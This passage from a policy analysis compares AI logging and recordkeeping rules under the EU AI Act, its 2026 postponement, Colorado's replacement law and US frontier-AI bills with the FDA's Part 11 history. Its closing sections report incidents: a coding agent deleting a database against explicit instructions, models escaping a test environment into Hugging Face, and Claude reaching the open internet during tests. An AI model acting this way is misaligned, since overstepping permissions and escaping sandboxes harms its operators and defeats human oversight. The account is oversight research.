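| Purposes of logs | Finding risks and substantial modifications; monitoring by the provider | Adds monitoring by the deployer |
| Method of logging | Had to conform to recognised standards or common specifications | No such condition |
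| Keeping logs | For an appropriate period | For an appropriate period of at least six months |
| Remote biometric identification | Four items | The same four items |
| Technical file | Eight points | Nine points, with a simplified form for small companies |
| General-purpose models | No separate duty | Separate documentation under Article 53 |
| Systems in the listed areas | All high-risk | Exempt if the provider documents that the system poses no significant risk |

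Removing the condition on standards was sensible, since no recognised standard for AI logging existed. The exemption in the last row should reduce the number of systems that need logs. It doesn't help most providers of CV screeners, because a system used in a listed area always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them from their personal data.

### What the official estimates counted

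The Commission's figures came from a supporting study, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Its researchers listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated how many minutes each would take an average company, and multiplied the total by an hourly wage of €32. Companies they consulted thought the wage too low, but the researchers kept it because it was the EU average for the information and communication sector. For documents and recordkeeping they arrived at these times per system:

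| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Keeping the datasets | 23 |
| Documenting programming and training | 215 |
| Documenting how the finished system works | 875 |
| Making records available on request | 338 |
| Protecting confidential information | 780 |
| **Total** | **2,231** |

That is about 37 hours, or €1,190. The researchers added €3,200 a year for 5% of a data officer's time, for a total of €4,390. They counted the work of describing the training data as part of a different requirement.

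The study's estimate of less than four hours to document programming and training looks optimistic beside the second point of Annex IV. The study was costing an outline that the Commission published in 2020, before Annex IV was proposed. This timing also helps explain a larger gap, which is that none of the five tasks involves the logs a system writes while it runs. The study mentions logs as something users might have to show to people affected by a decision, but does not estimate their cost. Its table for accuracy and robustness includes extra storage only as a question.

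The study estimated that all five requirements it examined would cost €29,277 a year for an AI system worth €170,000, or 17 percent of its value. The other four concerned training data, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Excluding work that companies would do anyway reduced the estimate to €18,629 by 2025.

The Commission used a much lower number. It left out accuracy and robustness, because companies have to make their products work regardless, and treated human oversight as a cost to users. After a further deduction for existing practice, the cost table in the Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* shows €6,000 to €7,000 per application for the provider, plus €3,000 to €7,500 where an outside body must check compliance. The Commission expected users to spend almost nothing on documentation,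 because the logs built in by providers would supply it. Like the FDA in 1997, it estimated the cost of writing documents and paid little attention to the systems that would produce the records.

The Commission also assumed that only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk, which gave a total cost of €100 million to €500 million in 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank critical of the Act, put the cost at €10.9 billion a year. That is close to the €11.4 billion the supporting study had projected for a rule covering every AI system in the EU. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the critics had missed that the requirements applied only to high-risk uses. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, add that the critics overlooked differences between the study and the Commission's own assessment, which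 excluded some of the study's costs.

The critics' total was too high, but a single company could still pay far more than €7,000. The Act requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that worked on the supporting study, estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A maker of medical devices already has such a system, but a small firm that sells hiring software may not.

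### The unfinished logging standards

Because Article 12 gives little detail on what to log, companies will look to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the Act before publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal, and that publication gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of compliance.

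Two logging standards were still being written in June 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side, and the European standard, EN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the Act (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
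| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging in AI systems generally | Draft in November 2025, final draft by June 2026; European publication planned for June 2027 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Adopted in July 2026; in force since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) |

If CEN keeps to its plan, companies will have the European logging standard six months before Article 12 starts to apply to the listed uses, though the Commission will need some of that time to check the standard. The plan may slip again, as the comment stage began 15 months after the February 2025 due date in CEN's *prEN 18229-1*. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, attributed early delays across the AI standards to the difficulty of agreeing on what each should cover.

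In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to save time by letting an AI standard skip its final vote if the comment stage went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafters will address any comments in the next version, which they will start immediately after publication. Companies will get their standard sooner, but they may have to build their logs to a first version that the drafters already plan to revise.

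The European draft gives providers a method for choosing what to log:

1. The provider identifies the hazardous situations that its system could create, using a separate standard on risk management that was also still a draft in May 2026.
2. It answers a set of questions about them to decide how much traceability the system needs. If a harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause.
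3. It selects events that would help people analyse those situations, detect substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use.
4. It keeps reassessing the selection while the system is in use.

The second step could extend retention well past six months, but providers will disagree about which harms count. For example, they may disagree about a rejected job applicant, who can apply for other jobs but not for the one that has been filled.

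The draft also narrows the purpose of logging. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was still the version placed on the market and was operating within its intended purpose. A log could meet that test without showing why the system rejected a particular person. To find out why, that person would have to rely on a different part of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions deployers make using high-risk systems.

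CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists the events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, and interventions by human overseers. According to its introduction, logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, and developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". This uncertainty is a good reason to reassess regularly which events to log, but it also means that a provider can follow the method carefully and still find, after an incident, that it did not log the event that mattered.

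### One log entry from a CV screener

Suppose a company sells an online service that scores job applications and recommends which ones a recruiter should read. Neither the Act nor the draft standards prescribe the exact fields, but an entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 09:31:07 | Puts events in order |
| Version | Screener 3.2, model trained in January | Shows whether this is the version the provider assessed |
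| Vacancy | Accounts clerk, shortlist threshold 70 | Shows whether the use fits the intended purpose |
| Applicant | Code A-20417 | Links the entry to an application without a name |
| Input | Reference to the stored CV and a digital fingerprint of the file | Reveals whether anyone has changed the CV since |
| Output | Score 64, not shortlisted, main factors in the score | Records what the system recommended |
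| Warning | Four-year career break, rare in the training data | Flags a possible risk |

If a recruiter then reads the CV and shortlists the applicant anyway, the system writes a second entry with the recruiter's code, the time and the new decision. By comparing such pairs, the provider would learn which kinds of applicant the system underrates.

The fields above take up less than one kilobyte. Allowing 8 kilobytes per entry leaves room for the work history the software extracted from the CV and a fuller breakdown of the score. At one million entries a day, the system writes 8 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes in six months. That would be a very large service, handling 250,000 applications a day at four entries each.

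Storage is cheap at this scale. At an assumed price of €0.02 per gigabyte a month, 1.5 terabytes costs €30 a month. Entries ten times as large would cost €300 a month. Keeping the CVs as well, at 200 kilobytes each, would add about 9 terabytes, or €180 a month.

The larger costs are likely to come from labor. Staff have to decide what triggers each entry. If the threshold for flagging an unusual CV is too low, the log fills with warnings nobody reads, and if it is too high, the log misses applicants whom the system handles badly. Engineers then have to test that the system writes entries correctly, including when it crashes while scoring an applicant or when an update changes the format. Some of this work has to be repeated with each new version.

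Reviewing the logs costs even more. The Act requires deployers to monitor the system but does not specify how many log entries they must read. If staff check one application in a thousand and spend two minutes on each, the reviews will take just over eight hours a day. At the supporting study's wage of €32 an hour, that comes to about €8,000 a month, more than 250 times the cost of storing the log. Automatic checks could reduce this cost, but someone would have to design them and follow up on the results.

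Privacy adds work regardless of file size. After six months the log would cover about 45 million applications, most of them unsuccessful. Data protection law still applies if the company replaces names with codes but can link the entries back to people. The company has to restrict access, answer applicants who ask what it holds about them, and delete entries on time while keeping those it needs for a complaint. In the consultation before the 2021 proposal, some respondents warned that recordkeeping could conflict with the right to have personal data erased.

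Monitoring for discrimination makes this harder. The provider can use the log to check whether the system rejects women or older people more often only if the log includes applicants' sex and age. Including them would make a leak more damaging and could let recruiters with access to the log see details that should not influence them. The company could keep those details in a separate file that only a few people can open, but it would then have two sets of records to protect.

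## 2025 and 2026: postponement in Europe and new proposals in the United States

The logging and documentation duties in the EU's AI Act were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days before that date postponed them. In the United States, Colorado repealed and replaced its AI law less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. In both places lawmakers acted before companies had to comply, whereas the FDA eased Part 11 six years after it took effect. In the same months, members of Congress and the White House were asking developers of the most capable models for more records and outside audits.

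### Why the EU moved the dates

European companies had been asking for relief. In an October position paper on behalf of AI start-ups and smaller firms, EAIF (2025) warned that the standards for high-risk systems were unlikely to be fully available in time. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a postponement in a larger package that also covered data protection and cybersecurity law. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the AI part went ahead separately so that the new dates would apply before the old ones took effect. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

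The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the AI Act were all late, which had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

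In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, a commentary on the Commission's proposal, Caroli considers the delay in setting up enforcement authorities a more substantial problem than the delay in standards, which has received more attention. The Act can apply without standards because companies may show compliance in other ways, but it cannot work without authorities to enforce it.

That is legally correct, but it understates what companies would have faced in August 2026. The draft European logging standard had been released for comment only in May 2026, and its drafters planned to publish the standard in May 2027. Without the postponement, companies would have had to design their logs from the general wording of Article 12, then perhaps rebuild them once the standard appeared.

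### What changed in the text

The postponement did not change the logging duties. The regulation does not amend Article 12, which requires automatic logs, or Articles 19 and 26, which require providers and deployers to keep them for at least six months. It also does not amend Article 18, which requires providers to keep the technical file for ten years, or the list of what that file must contain. It amends Article 11, which requires the file, only for smaller companies.

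| Duty | Change in 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and keeping logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | New dates only | Delay |
| Technical file (Article 11) | New dates; more companies may use the simplified form | Delay and simplification |
| Plan for monitoring a system after sale | Guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, replaces a binding template | Simplification |
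| Registering systems that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Kept, with two fewer entries on the form | Simplification |
| AI used as a safety part of a product | Clearer and narrower definition | Reduced scope |
| AI in machinery | Moves to the EU's machinery law | Transfer |

The simplified form was originally for small and medium-sized companies, but small mid-caps may now use it too. According to the law firm Cooley (2025), these are companies that have outgrown the smaller category but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. They still have to cover every point on the list, but in less detail. For example, a company with 600 staff that sells a CV screener must explain where its training data came from.

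The new definition of a safety part affects more systems, because an AI system that falls outside it may need no logs. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety part, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, for example, a program that predicts which floor will be busiest would probably fall outside the definition, while one that detects a person in the doorway would fall within it. The FDA took six years to draw a similar boundary for companies subject to Part 11.

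For AI in products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where companies may set aside particular duties, including those on logs and technical files, because other EU product law already gives equal or better protection. A medical device maker might then prepare one technical file instead of two. This power does not extend to Article 26, so hospitals and other deployers would still have to retain the logs they control.

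The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, technical documentation and how long providers keep logs. Machine makers will therefore have one law to follow instead of two, but they will probably still have to keep logs.

### The systems that the delay exempts

The AI Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before the Act's high-risk duties start only if the system's design later changes significantly. Postponing those duties therefore also enlarged the group of legacy systems.

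Under the original timetable, a company that first sold a CV screener in November 2027 would have needed logs from the first sale. Under the new one, it can keep selling the same version without logs after December 2027. The exemption covers every unit of a type and model once one unit is lawfully on the market. It ends if the company significantly changes the design, and retraining the model on new hiring decisions might count as such a change. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

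Most AI products change often, so few are likely to stay exempt for long. But the rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and delay major improvements afterwards. Applicants rejected by an exempt screening tool may never benefit from the logs.

### New demands in the same regulation

The regulation also added requirements, including some about records and a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

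One provision covers companies that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, as an employer might by adapting a general office assistant to rank job applicants. The employer then takes on the provider's duties, including the technical file, but knows little about how the assistant works. The original supplier must give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will probably do so in their terms of use.

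Another addition expands the role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It now also supervises many AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. In those cases it can order a company to retain any data and documents the Office needs for an investigation. Such an order could preserve logs beyond six months, but it could not recover logs the company had already deleted.

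The regulation also lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to check whether a system is biased. An employer using a CV screener may do this only if other data would not be enough. It must control and document access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Using such data makes it easier to find discrimination that a company cannot find in logs that omit the relevant characteristic, but it adds paperwork.

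### Critics of the postponement

Some critics say the EU changed too little. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act's main problems lie in its design. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as health care, policing and education, so a standard that suits one field may mean little in another. Few organisations can assess products under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline comes. Raposo adds that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to manage it.

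The Good Lobby, a civil society group, also objects that "a delay is not a solution" and suggests that a law meant to simplify the rules may have complicated them further.

For logging, the criticism is only partly fair. The extra time should be enough to finish a first European standard if its drafters keep to their plan, and companies will then have a way to comply that they lacked in 2026. But the standard will let each provider choose which events to log, and the postponement does not change that. White & Case similarly notes, from the companies' side, that the new dates do not materially reduce the work.

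Other critics feared that the EU would weaken protection. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, gave a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they were concerned that the AI Office's new powers might impede independent supervision of EU institutions' use of AI, and they wanted data protection authorities to have a direct role when companies test AI under EU supervision.

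Lawmakers addressed several such objections. The final text excludes the EU institutions' systems from the AI Office's new powers. Cooley reports that lawmakers also restored a strict limit on the use of sensitive data and rejected the Commission's plan to drop a registration duty. That duty covers systems that operate in a listed area but that the provider considers harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules. Providers must still enter these systems in a public database, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption there. They must document their reasoning before selling the systems and show it to authorities on request.

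Keeping the register matters because a system exempt from the high-risk rules does not have to have logs, and without an entry in the register, an authority might not know that the company had claimed the exemption. Deleting the summary is a loss because outsiders can now see that a company claims the exemption, and under which condition, but not its argument for doing so.

The main loss of protection comes from the delay. For 16 more months, nobody has to log how a high-risk system in a listed area treats the people it scores, unless another law requires it. The duties as written are broadly consistent with the promise in the regulation's preamble to simplify compliance "without reducing the level of protection", but the delay is not.

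### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's first AI law, signed in May 2024, was the closest American counterpart to the EU's rules on high-risk systems. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk management programmes, assess their systems' impact every year, and notify the attorney general if they found discrimination.

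No company ever had to comply with Colorado's 2024 AI law, because the state repealed it before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Colorado had already moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026, and the law had drawn significant criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The AI company x.AI also challenged the law in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Legislators introduced a lighter replacement four days later. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 14 May.

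The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that x.AI's lawsuit could still delay it. It covers technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The annual assessments and risk programmes are gone. The duties that remain are mostly about documents:

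- Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, which categories of data they trained it on, its known limitations, and how to use and review it properly. They must also notify deployers of significant updates.
- Developers must keep the records needed to prove this for at least three years, including version numbers and lists of changes.
- Deployers must keep the records needed to prove their own compliance for at least three years after each decision.
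- If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days. On request it must also name the system and its version and describe the personal data used.

The law excludes spell-checkers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. Companies argued for years over whether Part 11 covered such ordinary software.

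Colorado's three-year retention period is six times the EU's minimum for logs, but the records may contain much less. If a Denver employer rejected an applicant in March 2027 after a CV screener gave them a low score, it should still be able to show in 2029 which version it used and how the developer had changed it. The law does not expressly require the employer to have kept the score. A Paris employer using a fully logged system might have recorded the score and the main factors behind it, then lawfully deleted them after six months.

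Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the legislature did not gut the law's protections. The new version covers financial and health care organisations and prevents developers and deployers from using contracts to pass on responsibility for discrimination. The firm thinks this may push companies to adopt safeguards that the law no longer requires.

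Some companies will probably still assess their systems, because a careful assessment would help them defend against a lawsuit. Others may decide not to, because an assessment that found a problem would help the other side. The 2024 law would have required assessments, and the end of that requirement is the clearest loss from the repeal. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The attorney general's rules on explaining adverse decisions are due by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, so companies may have little or no time to read them before they have to comply.

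### State laws for the largest developers

Other American rules focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and do not cover hiring software. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers of these models should write and publish safety frameworks.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If they remove confidential passages from a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires a published framework, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

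These documents describe how a company manages risk. They would help an investigator judge whether a developer had followed its own procedures, but not reconstruct what a model did on a particular day. The duties cost little to meet compared with logging and apply to only a handful of companies, so cost is less likely to force a retreat like the FDA's.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have spent 2026 deciding whether to add to these state laws or override them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes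 Federal*.

On 23 July they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer and include model cards (short documents describing a model and its tests), risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills and none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

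In a letter to Senate leaders that month, safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued that documents were not enough and that audits must be mandatory and independent, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. They also asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal rules.

Congress had moved in that direction by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, none of them yet law:

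| Proposal | Main approach |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability when a model harms third parties through unintended actions |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which reverses the position in the June draft.

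The proposals would also use records differently. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to satisfy the regulator before release, so missing evidence could delay a product. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside the company could examine its systems directly, so they would depend less on what it chose to write down, a weakness of every rule that relies on a company's own documents. This would require enough skilled officials, which no proposal can guarantee, and most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

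### Audits under the White House accord

The nearest American deadlines come from a voluntary agreement. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, and on 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set dates for four of its goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord "nonbinding". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies involved as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

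They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These controls are a company's own checks on how it develops and uses its models, such as requiring a second person to approve a risky test. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that reviews by company boards are also set for January.

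The companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, which could cause trouble. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, public companies waited three years for similar guidance, and many kept more records than they needed in the meantime. A one-month gap is much less serious if the January standards arrive on time and specify what evidence is enough. Otherwise each company will have to settle that question with an auditor it has chosen and pays.

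## Whether AI logging rules are repeating the Part 11 sequence

Part 11 had six features before the FDA narrowed it in 2003. The table compares them with the logging and documentation duties in the EU's AI Act and in the FRONTIER Act, the US House bill on frontier models. Of the three leading proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act relies most on documents, so it is the closest to a recordkeeping rule.

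| Feature | Part 11 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear trigger | No definition of when data became a record | Listed uses, but open-ended on which events to log | Developer's size |
| Uniform controls | Nearly every control for every record | Same duties for every high-risk system, at a depth that suits its purpose | Duties grow with size |
| No exemption for existing systems | Five months to comply | Older systems exempt until redesigned | Matters little, because a developer can document a model it has already released |
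| Guidance after the duty | First draft after four years | Standards late, so lawmakers postponed the duty | A new regulator would have to write it |
| Cost estimate that assumed free choice | "No net costs" | Priced the documents but not the running logs | Too early to test |
| Named methods | Audit trail, among others | Only for remote biometric identification | Names documents, not methods |

Part 11 had all six features at once, so its history cannot show which of them did the most damage.

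### The evidence on each feature

The AI Act makes it much clearer than Part 11 did which systems it covers. A company that sells CV screeners can find its product on the Act's list, while a drug company in 2000 had to work out which of several hundred computer systems held required records. The Act leaves open how much a covered system must log. That uncertainty is less expensive, because a wrong guess makes one log too long or too short and does not add hundreds of systems to a company's compliance costs.

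Whether the logging rules apply still depends on how people use a system. A recruiter might paste ten CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best three. Ranking applicants is a listed use, but nobody set up the chatbot to log it, and the employer may never find out. The FDA's 2003 test for Part 11 records had the same weakness because it also depended on use.

The evidence on uniform controls is mixed. Article 12 requires traceability that suits a system's purpose, so a provider can log an exam-scoring tool in less detail than a credit-scoring one. But the Act has no official tiers within the high-risk category, so both tools carry the same logging, retention and documentation duties. The provider chooses how much detail to log, and an authority may later disagree, which is roughly the position companies were in after the FDA issued Part 11 in 1997.

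Part 11 applied to every database already in use, whereas the AI Act lets a company keep selling an existing product without logging until it significantly changes the product's design.

The closest parallel with Part 11 is late guidance. The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and the European logging standard was still a draft two years later. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turned the Act's requirements into practical checks and cited ISO/IEC 24970 for operational logs, although that standard was unfinished too. The EU did postpone the duties before companies had to comply. The Commission had proposed tying the new start dates to the readiness of supporting measures, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers chose fixed delays instead. Companies now know the date, but the duty will start in December 2027 even if the standard isn't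 ready.

The FDA said Part 11 had no net cost because companies could stay on paper. The Commission instead published an estimated cost per system, and a provider cannot avoid the Act by choosing another kind of record. But both estimates left out most of the work on the systems themselves.

For most systems, the Act also does not specify a logging method. In practice, companies could still settle on one once following the logging standard gives them a presumption of compliance. A provider that departs from the standard will have to show that its own approach is good enough. Many will find it easier to copy the standard's list of events, but they will still have a choice, which section 11.10 did not give drug companies.

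The FRONTIER Act matches Part 11 on fewer points. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills. The largest companies it targets already produce similar documents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The bill is most likely to resemble Part 11 in its late guidance, because the Commerce Department would need to set up a regulator before anyone could explain the details. American agencies normally estimate costs when they propose rules, so the cost test would come after the bill became law.

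An open-ended duty and late guidance were enough to make companies over-comply under Part 11 and under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. AI providers could do the same in 2027 by logging everything they can. For them, unlike for drug makers, too much logging would also create a privacy problem.

### What is different about AI records

Drug makers' predicate rules still applied after the FDA scaled back Part 11 in 2003, and the agency later used them to bring audit trails back. Many AI systems have no equivalent rules. Financial and device law already require banks and medical device makers to keep records. Discrimination law forbids certain outcomes in hiring, but it does not require an employer to log how its CV screener reached a score. If authorities stopped enforcing Article 12 for hiring tools, a rejected applicant could still sue, but might find that no record of the score existed.

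Relief is also harder to grant in Europe. The FDA needed only guidance to suspend its own requirements. The Commission could not do that to a duty in an EU regulation, so it needed an amending law. The one the European Parliament and Council adopted rolled back nothing already in force. National authorities could still quietly leave the duty unenforced by not asking for logs, which stay with the company until someone does. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which covers AI in human resources, notes that providers must give authorities access to logs on request.

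A deeper difference is whether anyone can explain the recorded decision. When a Part 11 audit trail shows that an analyst changed 94.1 percent to 98.3 percent, an investigator can ask the analyst why. A log from a CV screener might show the CV and a score of 64, but there is no analyst to ask. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. People working alongside AI assistants could reconstruct a decision from memory. When an agent works alone, the only record of its reasoning is what the surrounding software captures, and ordinary traces capture tool calls, outputs and timings. The paper proposes recording the agent's intentions, observations and inferences as it works. That would help, although the reasons a model writes are also an output and may not be what produced the decision.

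A log can therefore comply with the law and still be of little use. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 yet fail to show that a person could oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires. For example, an entry might show that a recruiter opened an application at 09:31:07 and confirmed the rejection four seconds later. An investigator would need to know whether the recruiter could see that a career break had lowered the score, but the entry would show only that a person was involved.

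Part 11 records mostly describe batches and equipment, while AI logs often contain what people wrote. If an applicant tells a hiring agent that she can't attend an interview on Tuesday because she has chemotherapy, a full log keeps that message for as long as everything else, and engineers looking for a software fault may read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, credentials and private records to developers and auditors who do not need them. It recommends limits on purpose, access and retention, and a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires.

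It can also be unclear who holds the record. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures all of it. One agent might read CVs, another check references and a third write to applicants, each on a different supplier's software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping these trails coherent. That works for an employer with one main supplier, but not for an agent on someone's own computer. There, as *Right to History* (2026) points out, the user is provider, deployer and overseer at once, and no company controls the log.

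### Whether AI logs are complete, read and useful

The most direct evidence that logs are useful comes from a simulation in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026). It modelled organisations that use an AI model they do not own, and varied how fully those organisations logged the model's inputs and outputs.

| Input and output logs | Failures diagnosed | Catastrophic failure rate |
|---|---|---|
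| None | 0% | 6.17% |
| Partial | 37.41% | 5.04% |
| Complete | 78.57% | 3.41% |

The simulated organisations could not diagnose any failures without logs, which is close to true by definition. The other rows are more informative. Partial logs left most failures unexplained, and even complete logs left about a fifth unexplained. The size of these effects depends on the researchers' assumptions, so the figures support keeping complete logs but cannot be used to predict what a real employer would gain.

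Real incidents suggest that records usually omit what authorized an agent's action. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) examined three cases in which coding agents reportedly took damaging actions, and rated the public records of each as 57.1 percent complete. The records showed which agent acted and what it did, but not which policy or permission allowed the action, and the agent's reasoning remained unclear. One case rests on a user's forum post, and the companies may hold fuller logs than they published, so the scores describe what outsiders can reconstruct.

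In one case, in July 2025, an AI assistant on the coding platform Replit deleted a database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), investigators could establish that the agent had acted, but perhaps not who had authorised the action, under which policy, or on what reasoning.

This gap exists because engineers design traces for their own work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example of a booking log that records a call to an airline's system but not whether the traveller saw the final fare before the purchase. That log is complete for someone fixing a software fault but nearly useless to the traveller. The paper also reports that people whose accounts or work an agent had changed often had no equivalent record of their own.

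Adding the missing fields need not slow a system down much. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before an agent carried it out, and creating tamper-evident records in the process, added less than ten milliseconds. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. The paper also warns that a dashboard of prompts and tool names can still fail an audit if it omits approvals and who made each request.

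Companies also have to read their logs, and the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own logged test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet.

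Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other cases as severe as the first four.

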